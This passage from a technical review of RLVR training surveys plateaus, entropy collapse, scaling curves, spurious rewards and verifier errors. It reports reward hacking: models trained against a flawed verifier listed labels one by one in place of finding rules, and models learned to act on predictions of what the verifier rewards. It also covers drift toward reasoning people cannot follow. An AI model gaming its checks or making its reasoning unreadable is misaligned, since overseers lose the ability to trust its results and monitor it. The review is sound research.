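where $p_0$ is the initial rate and $c$ is a constant if the gradient gap stays the same size. A model that starts at 0.01% would spend 99% of the time before its takeoff below 1%, although it improves throughout. A plot of the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help to tell steady growth from a sudden discovery.

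The plateau lasts about $1/(c\,p_0)$, so if the first phase raises the initial success rate tenfold, the plateau becomes a tenth as long. This fits with what Sun and colleagues also found, that a short period of partial credit speeds up training even when the model already succeeds occasionally.

Storing successful programs and reusing them in later groups also shortened the plateau, but the model improved more slowly afterward. Showing the model which tests it had failed shortened the plateau too, but made training less stable.

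Partial credit doesn't always lead to full solutions. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests the model passed rose a little and then leveled off, but the model never solved a puzzle. One likely reason is that a crude program can pass many tests. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. Improving on it may require a different design.

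Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were closely related to the target family. Training on puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for that family, and the model went on to solve nearly all of the target puzzles. Training on equally difficult puzzles that treat colors as binary numbers did not prepare it for them.

### Scores for individual steps

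Mathematics problems have no separate tests that a solution can pass one by one, so partial credit has to come from estimating how good each step is. Like VinePPO, a Monte-Carlo reward does this by cutting the solution at several points and generating new continuations from each.

Singh and colleagues measured how much computation this takes, using five cuts with four continuations each. The continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens, so the same token budget allowed 50 updates instead of 584. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind with equal tokens and 7.8 behind with equal training time. Using a single continuation per cut narrowed these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points. A version that needed less computation, in which a small predictor estimated the chance of success, finished 0.7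 points ahead of GRPO with equal tokens and 0.7 behind with equal training time.

These experiments used ordinary MATH problems, many of which the model could already solve, so they don't directly test whether step scores can start learning when the model solves none of its problems. The Monte-Carlo version would probably fail in that case because it needs some continuations to succeed, and VinePPO did fail when Prakash and Buvanesh tried it on their graph task. Partial credit from software tests requires no separate scoring, since the verifier already runs the tests, and it can reward a program that fails overall but passes some of them.

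Another option is a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge steps. It can give different scores to different failures, but its mistakes can mislead the model in training. In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues use it only when every rollout in a group fails. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$. VeriGate then normalizes these sums within the group to get advantages, as GRPO does with rewards. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so an early step gets credit for what follows it. A rollout with more steps can also get larger sums without being any better.

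The next table shows the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final answer only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, final answer only | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all rollouts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups made the largest difference. VeriGate's advantage over GRPO was 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC.

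During ordinary training, VeriGate reduced the share of problems without any success faster than GRPO did. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on problems that still had no success after one pass of GRPO, however, the verifier's reward stayed close to zero with every method. The step scores gave the model something to learn from, but this did not lead it to correct answers.

The scorer may be the reason, since its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder DAPO-MATH. A process reward model is probably least reliable on problems where the verifier gives no signal.

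### Worked solutions and practice problems

SFT on worked solutions does not require the model to solve the problem itself, but it can make the model's output less varied, which gives later reinforcement learning fewer distinct attempts to learn from. When Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned their model on one stored solution per problem before reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose at first, but entropy collapsed and pass@64 fell after about 100 iterations. Human solutions also usually leave out the exploration and checking that a reasoning model relies on. In the earlier version of *POPE*, fine-tuning on such solutions reduced variety without making the model much more successful.

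*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma et al., 2025) proposes ReLIFT, which limits supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the hardest problems. ReLIFT trains mainly with reinforcement learning, collects worked solutions to problems the model fails, and occasionally switches to SFT on those solutions. This should disturb the model less than a long SFT stage at the start, but it still requires a source of worked solutions.

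SOAR, from *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (January 2026), doesn't need worked solutions. One copy of the model writes practice problems, and a second copy trains on them. The first copy earns a reward when the second improves on a set of hard problems. This is like adding easier problems by hand, except that SOAR uses the second copy's improvement to determine which problems are useful. The method takes a lot of compute, because evaluating a set of practice problems requires training a model on them.

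### What each remedy needs

Every remedy needs a way to check the final result. The table lists what else each one needs and where it is likely to fail.

| Remedy | Additional requirement | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up | More rollouts | Success rates too low to sample, or mostly lucky guesses |
| QuestA, POPE | A reference solution for each problem | Prefixes that miss the key idea or leave too little to do |
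| PrefixRL | One correct solution, from any model | Problems that no available model ever solves |
| NuRL | A model that can explain a known answer | Hints that come too early or reveal the answer |
| Partial test credit | Graded tests | Tasks where crude programs pass many tests |
| VeriGate | A trained process reward model | Problems too hard for it to judge |
| ReLIFT | Worked solutions, often from a stronger model | Solutions unlike the model's own reasoning |
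| SOAR | Compute for repeated training runs | Practice problems that need different skills |

No study has compared all of these methods on the same model and problems. PrefixRL provides the best evidence of a gain that remains when the model no longer gets help, because its comparison counted the compute used to find the solutions. Sun and colleagues' result is the most dramatic, but it comes from a narrow family of puzzles whose tests take little compute and give partial credit. A short prefix is therefore a reasonable first choice for mathematics problems with a known solution. If only the answer is known, a developer can sample for a solution and reuse it as PrefixRL does, or use hints if sampling finds none.

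## Why does a run that was improving level off?

A run can improve for hundreds of steps and then level off. The training set may have run out of useful problems, the model's attempts may have become too alike, or the model may be forgetting problems as fast as it learns new ones. The training recipe can also set a limit. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics.

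### A fixed training set loses its signal

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, and these become rarer as the model learns to solve more of its training problems. Suppose a training set has 10,000 problems. At the start, the model nearly always solves 3,000, sometimes solves 4,000, and almost never solves the other 3,000. The table shows how these invented counts change during a run in which the model never gets better at the hardest 3,000.

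| Stage | Success on 3,000 easy | Success on 4,000 learnable | Success on 3,000 unsolved | Average success | Mixed groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 30% | 0.05% | 39% | 55% |
| Middle | 99% | 95% | 0.05% | 68% | 16% |
| Late | 99.9% | 99% | 0.05% | 70% | 3.5% |

The average levels off near 70% because the other 30% of the problems are out of reach. By then, a pass through the whole set produces about 345 mixed groups, only 12 of them from the unsolved problems. Filling each batch with mixed groups would take 29 times as many rollouts as the batch holds, up from 1.8 times at the start.

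One response is to stop training on problems the model already solves reliably. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped a problem once its success rate reached 90%, which improved the final result in a direct comparison. With their 16 rollouts per problem, 81% of groups at that success rate still contain both correct and incorrect answers, so the filter removes problems that still provide a training signal. The benefit probably comes from spending those rollouts on harder problems. In the late stage of the example, the filter would let the model attempt each unsolved problem about three times as often for the same compute, but still only one group in 250 would contain a success.

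Running out of useful problems probably isn't why most published runs level off. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well after training on roughly 600 problems as on 17,000. If a shortage of fresh problems had been the limit, the larger set should have helped. In *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same model's training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled at around step 140. The training problems were still providing a signal, so something else must have held back the test score.

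### Trading variety for accuracy

One candidate is the loss of entropy, which makes a model's attempts more alike. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured entropy and test accuracy in 11 base models as they trained on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. In runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed

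$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b - a$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 and 38% at 0.1, and it can never exceed 40%. A model that has spent most of its entropy has little left to gain.

The formula predicts well within such runs. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms that compute advantages differently gave the same curve.

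Their explanation for the fall in entropy starts with a single choice of token. If $\pi$ is a token's probability and $A$ its advantage, one policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log \pi,\ \pi A)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens the model already favors also tend to earn rewards. Training then makes those tokens even more likely, and entropy falls. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) confirms that, under GRPO, updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it, and that the net change in entropy approaches zero later in training.

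A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues tried two ways to limit how much training changes the probabilities of these tokens. Clip-Cov ignores the updates from a small random sample of them, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Clip-higher, an older method, lets the probability of rare, successful tokens rise further before clipping stops it.

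| Model | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

These gains also show that changing the training method can raise the ceiling, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal.

It is not clear that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy falls and accuracy rises fastest at the start of training, so plotting one against the other could give a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. Experiments that change entropy directly are more informative, but their results are mixed. When Cui and colleagues added a reward for entropy, small amounts did almost nothing and large ones made entropy explode. An intermediate amount kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. Jin and colleagues adjusted the reward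 during training to keep entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a run without this adjustment, so the model didn't have to lose entropy to improve.

Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy depended on the benchmark. It was +0.42 on AIME 2024, close to zero on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, whereas the formula implies a rank correlation of −1 within a run. These results come from one model. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that several methods kept entropy at a moderate level but performed much worse than its own method, which also shapes how entropy changes over time.

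Low entropy can still stop learning. At zero entropy, the model gives the same response to a problem every time, so no group contains both correct and incorrect responses. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which uniform rewards remove the gradient and the model then stagnates. Adding more problems would help only if the model's responses to them still varied.

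### Familiar answers first, better ones later

A longer run might recover some of the lost variety. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training first favors familiar successes and only later moves toward rare but better ones. They illustrate this with a model that chooses among three actions: one familiar and fairly good, one rare and better, and one familiar and wrong.

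The model gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the baseline is the exact average reward $\bar r$, their formula for the expected change in an action's logit simplifies to

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\pi\,(r - \bar r)$$

An action therefore gains quickly only if it is both common and better than average. The table applies the formula to two moments in a run, with invented numbers and $\eta = 1$.

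| Action | Reward | Early probability | Early change | Late probability | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, fairly good | 0.5 | 50% | +0.12 | 99.5% | −0.0025 |
| Rare, better | 1 | 1% | +0.007 | 0.5% | +0.0025 |
| Familiar, wrong | 0 | 49% | −0.13 | 0% | 0 |

Early on, the familiar good action gains probability about 16 times as fast as the better one, mostly taken from the wrong one. Once the wrong action is gone, the average reward is slightly above 0.5, so the familiar action is now worse than average and its probability starts to fall. Yao and colleagues saw the same two stages in simulations.

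The second stage starts slowly. In the late column, the better action's logit rises about a fiftieth as fast as the familiar action's did at first. Only 4% of groups of eight would contain the better action, and the rest would produce no update. A developer could easily mistake this slow start for a permanent plateau.

The example also works only if the rare action earns a higher reward than the other good action, whereas most verifiers give every correct answer a 1. If both good actions earned 1, their probabilities would stop changing once the wrong action disappeared, and the rare one would stay rare. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratios in the update create differences between correct answers, but those ratios don't measure which answer is better. The example fits better if the actions are methods chosen early in a solution. A familiar method that leads to the right answer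 half the time has an expected reward of 0.5, while a rare method that always works has an expected reward of 1.

Their experiments on language models support the narrower conclusion that learning from failures can preserve variety without hurting accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO-N, which updates the model only on rollouts with negative advantages. Accuracy on the MATH test set was similar, but entropy collapsed with GRPO and rose above the base model's with GRPO-N. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 67% with GRPO-N and 47% with GRPO, a difference of six problems, while on AIME 2024 both reached 73%. These results don't establish that a long ordinary run will enter the second stage.

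### Problems learned and lost

Accuracy can level off while a model is still learning to solve new problems, because it also forgets how to solve others. Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each test problem at several points in a run. For each pair of checkpoints, they counted the problems that only the later model could solve and those that only the earlier one could. The model learned new problems throughout the run but lost others, often more than 10% of the test set and up to 35% between distant checkpoints. Early in training it learned more than it forgot, but the two rates later became equal, and accuracy either stopped rising or fell.

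Some of this forgetting may be chance. If one success in 32 attempts counts as solving a problem, a model with a constant 2% success rate has a 25% chance of solving the problem at one checkpoint and failing it at the next, and the same chance of the reverse. But chance alone would not make losses larger between distant checkpoints, so at least some of the forgetting is probably real.

RLoop, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, tries to keep what each stage of the run discovers.

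1. Run reinforcement learning for a fixed number of steps and save rollouts from many points along the way.
2. Keep the correct rollouts on problems that the model found hard.
3. Return to the model from before step 1 and fine-tune it on those rollouts.
4. Use the result as the starting point for the next round.

Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, RLoop reached 34.4% accuracy and 55.7% pass@32, compared with 31.5% and 48.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger gain in pass@32 would be expected if RLoop recovers solutions that a single run would lose. These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from retaining old solutions and how much from concentrating training on hard problems, because RLoop does both.

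### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues studied the plateau at the level of the whole run, without assuming a particular cause. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models mainly on mathematics and tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. After an early period that they excluded, the success rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve in the amount of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

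Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose $R_0$ is 30%, $A$ is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 2. The model reaches 45% after 2,000 hours, 54% after 4,000, 58% after 8,000 and 59.5% after 16,000. Each doubling uses twice as many GPU-hours as the previous one but adds less than half as many percentage points.

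In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also compared recipes by fitting a curve to each. The ceilings of these curves had a margin of error of about 0.02.

| Change to the recipe | Effect |
|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the model's final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
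| CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO's loss | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Up to 32,000 generated tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Updating the model while it is still generating rollouts | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| A different way of scaling advantages | Little difference |
| More rollouts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Little difference |

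The gain from higher precision came from smaller rounding errors, not from the problems or how the model explored. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and GRPO-style updates depend on the ratio between them. Rounding errors in these probabilities can therefore lower the level at which a run settles. When the ratio is large, CISPO caps it but keeps the token in the update, whereas the clipping in DAPO's loss can discard the token's update altogether.

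These results are more consistent with the entropy experiments than they first appear. Cui and colleagues found the same ceiling with three ways of calculating advantages, and Khatri and colleagues also saw little effect from changing how advantages are scaled. Like Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the changes to the loss that raised the ceiling affect which tokens' probabilities can change and by how much.

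However, changes that raise the ceiling can't be sharply separated from changes that affect speed. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. For example, higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL, although it still helped a larger one. Dropping mastered problems raised the ceiling in the initial comparison, but the paper's summary lists the choice of problems among the factors that mainly affect speed. A change seems to raise the ceiling when it fixes what is limiting that particular recipe.

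In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the S-curve on Qwen3-14B-Base. They fitted it to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. For comparison, they also fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fits matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code leveled off as the S-curve predicted.

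An early fit can therefore predict a ceiling that the run shows no sign yet of reaching. Predictions were also less reliable on coding and planning benchmarks than on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had tested on problems from the same source as the training set, which makes a smooth curve easier to obtain.

### What long runs change

ProRL, a procedure from NVIDIA, combines several of these remedies to keep a small model improving. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used dynamic sampling to avoid uniform groups, and they used clip-higher and a high sampling temperature to keep the rollouts varied. In their tests, raising the temperature alone delayed the collapse of entropy but did not prevent it.

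Liu and colleagues also kept a small penalty in ProRL for drifting from the reference model. Cui and colleagues had found that such a penalty made results worse, but they trained base models, whereas ProRL began with a model that could already write long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the penalty helped.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model can itself cause a plateau, because it grows as the model moves further away. ProRL therefore sometimes replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients. Under Mroueh's idealized rule for GRPO, the success rate settles at a level that depends on the reference model. But if each improved model becomes the next reference, the rule has no stopping point below 100%. ProRL's penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so clearing the optimizer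 may have helped as much as replacing the reference.

Liu and colleagues trained in eight consecutive runs and intervened when progress stopped or something went wrong.

- Run 1 covered every subject except instruction following, and validation scores worsened toward the end.
- Run 2 began with a reset but kept the same settings, and scores rose again.
- Run 3 added instruction following and continued until the model began repeating answers without stopping.
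- Runs 4 and 5 penalized responses that did not end properly, and progress slowed again.
- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of rollouts per problem to 32 and included two more resets, after which scores rose.
- Run 8 doubled the context window to about 16,000 tokens and brought marginal improvements.

Run 2 gives the best evidence that the reset restarted progress, because nothing else changed. The other runs changed several things at once, so the effect of each change can't be separated. Compared with the starting model, average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The model probably had much more room to improve on the puzzles, which is one advantage of adding new kinds of task to a run that has leveled off. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), the original paper on the method, argues that long training also widens the range of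 problems the model can solve.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to more than 3,000 steps in ProRL v2. They kept the resets and the five subjects, and added a penalty on long responses, which they turned on and off during training. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving. But NVIDIA later acknowledged that ProRL had "hit a wall" too. After thousands of steps the gains shrank, and the model then stagnated or began to get worse.

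## What else does the reward teach besides correct reasoning?

RLVR makes everything about a rewarded rollout more likely, including its format, its wording and any mistakes that did not affect the answer. A model's score can therefore rise because it learned a habit that tends to accompany right answers, or because it found errors in the verifier. It may also learn to act on its predictions of what the verifier will reward. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the main study of this last effect used versions of OpenAI's o3.

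### How a habit spreads

Take any trait that a rollout either has or lacks, such as containing Python code. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts with the trait, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the chances of a reward with and without it. In the simplest model of training, each rollout's probability grows in proportion to its current size and its advantage. Adding this up over all rollouts with the trait, its share changes at a rate proportional to

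$$q(1-q)(p_1-p_0)$$

Training makes a trait more common whenever rollouts with it earn more reward than rollouts without it, even if the trait doesn't cause the success. In a real model, strengthening one trait can also strengthen others, because traits share parameters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring these selection pressures, to find out which of them make misaligned traits more common.

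### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the gains from training depend on rewarding correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with a different reward rule in each run. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
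| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the untrained model favored | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

These results did not carry over to most other models. Format and incorrect rewards also improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo2 models rarely gained from them and sometimes got worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed its AIME 2025 score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

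Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing code. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It solved 61% of the problems where it wrote code and 28% of the others. Training with the weak or meaningless rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

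Researchers also changed the models' use of Python directly. Before training, making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 22. Format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they were given only to responses without Python. Rewarding incorrect answers still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so the use of code can't fully explain the gains.

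Random rewards are the hardest case to explain, because they make $p_1$ and $p_0$ equal and so should not favor code. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, the limit GRPO places on how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose an update can raise or lower a probability by at most 20%. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so clipping never limits its increases, but it stops decreases at 0.72. Over many random updates, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. Without clipping, runs with random rewards did not improve reliably, and some got better or worse by chance.

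Other researchers dispute this explanation. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes two rival accounts. One is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining (contamination). When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. The other account is that stronger models benefit more, since the bias from clipping seems too small to matter and some non-Qwen models also improve.

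*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards after replacing the mathematics questions with random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still included the instruction to reason and give a numerical answer. The paper suggests that the instruction alone can elicit useful behavior and that some of the random updates then strengthen it.

These explanations could all be partly true. Whichever matters most, a Qwen2.5-Math model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method taught it to reason. Useful controls would be a run with random rewards, a newer benchmark, or a different model family.

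### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just one problem. Training on a geometry problem raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. An algebra problem worked about as well, with a best score of 74.0%. The algebra problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except the last, which is to find the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

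The model reached nearly 100% success on the sail problem within 100 steps, but its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Learning could continue because each step used 1,024 rollouts of the same problem, split into 128 groups, so even at 99.9% success about one group would contain a failure. An entropy bonus also kept the rollouts varied, and without it the model improved little after step 150.

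Wang and colleagues then varied which answer to this problem earned the reward. They also did a run with no reward, in which the entropy bonus was the main influence on the model. The table shows the best MATH-500 accuracy in each run.

| Rewarded answer | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8, from the answer key | 74.8% |
| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4% |
| 4, wrong but sometimes given by the base model | 57.0% |
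| 929725, wrong and never given | 64.4% |
| None | 65.4% |

About 29 of the 39 points gained with the answer key therefore required no reward. Much of this gain probably came from better formatting, since the base model often gave answers in a form the test did not accept. Wang and colleagues note that fixing the format also explains a large part of the gain from the full training set. Rewarding the wrong answer that the model could reach did more harm than rewarding the one it never gave, which had almost the same effect as giving no reward.

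The result also depends on the model. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on the full set raised it to 43.2%. When Shao and colleagues tried one-example training on several model families, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. The success of one-example training is therefore good evidence that a Qwen2.5-Math model needs little new information to do well on MATH-500, but much weaker evidence that one problem can teach a model mathematics.

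### Wrong answers that pass the check

A verifier that accepts a few wrong answers does the most damage on hard problems, where right answers are rare. If a fraction $p$ of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer in a fraction $e$ of attempts, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{e}{p+e}$$

The table shows this share for a verifier that wrongly accepts 5 attempts in 1,000.

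| True success rate | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 98% |

At a 50% success rate, a developer could probably ignore the error. At 0.1%, five of every six rewards go to wrong answers.

What the model learns then depends on the type of error. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at random, any particular wrong method rarely earns a reward, while a correct method always does, so training still favors the correct method on average. But individual updates are very noisy, because most of the answers they reinforce are wrong.

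Now suppose the verifier always accepts the same wrong method. That method and the correct one earn identical rewards, so in the simple model above both grow at the same relative rate, and the ratio of wrong to correct answers stays at five to one. When the measured success rate nears 100%, about 83% of the answers are wrong, and the reward curve does not show it.

*Checking the Checkers* also concludes that the structure of the verifier's errors and the model's existing abilities both matter. A model can't exploit a verifier's mistake if it never produces the flawed method that the verifier wrongly accepts. The number of genuine rewards, which is smallest on the hardest problems, helps determine whether the errors only slow training or make the final model worse.

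*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gives an example of a systematic flaw in a verifier. The task was to find a general logical rule that fits a set of examples, but the verifier checked only whether the output labeled each example correctly. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one instead.

### Database queries with the right output

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question about a database into a SQL query. The usual verifier runs the model's query and a reference query, then compares the results. But two queries can return the same rows and still mean different things. Suppose a question asks which customers spent more than $100 in 2025, and the test database contains only orders from that year. A query that ignores the date passes the check, and the reward makes the model more likely to ignore dates elsewhere.

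The reference queries can also be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, audited about 2,500 problems from the training set of BIRD, a widely used collection of such tasks, and found that the reference query was incorrect in 52.1% of them. On those problems, the verifier can reject a correct query and reward one that repeats the reference's mistake. In earlier work, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the training algorithm could not make up for incorrect labels.

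The researchers therefore had experts verify a new training set, BIRD-Platinum, and changed the reward to address two flaws in the usual check. That check can pass a query whose output matches the reference's by coincidence, and it can't tell whether a query used the background knowledge supplied with the question.

With both changes, their model scored above the 92.96% that people score on BIRD. For each task, it wrote 16 queries and chose one with the most common result, which cost $0.56. It was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 12 to 15% of their cost. The comparison with people is only approximate, because the model's score comes from a corrected benchmark, Arcwise-Plat-SQL. It would also be fairer to compare one query from the model with one from a person.

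### Reasoning that people cannot follow

A verifier that checks only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the model to write its reasoning in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what can happen as a result. They define language drift as the average KL divergence between human text and the model's text on the same prompts:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

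Drift provably has no upper limit in RLVR, even if the expected reward never falls during training. SFT does limit drift, because it compares the model's reasoning with a fixed set of texts, and a model that moved too far from them would do worse on the SFT objective.

The paper's third theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning fully readable without some loss of performance. Consistent with this, DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for staying in one language made its reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced its performance.

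However, the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning must be harder to read. Sullivan and Koller's divergence measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and it grows without limit as a model becomes certain of an answer that people sometimes get wrong. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model that is right 99.99% of the time has a divergence of about 3.0, and one that is right 99.999999% of the time has a divergence of about 6.7, even if both write perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answer alone can produce the drift, but reply that if people's reasoning on a problem leads to wrong answers, a model that writes the same reasoning before a right answer must be using the words differently.

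The theorems also leave open how much drift occurs in practice. Sullivan and Koller expected it mainly on tasks that are new to the base model, where the model must discover new behavior. They trained three small models on GSM8K with SFT and with DAPO, using five random seeds for each combination. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other models guess the final answer without seeing the question. In the last column of the table, a negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT.

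| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Readability compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a model's first and last answers, because the base models often answered the question and then wrote new questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The other two models had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. This was still true when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

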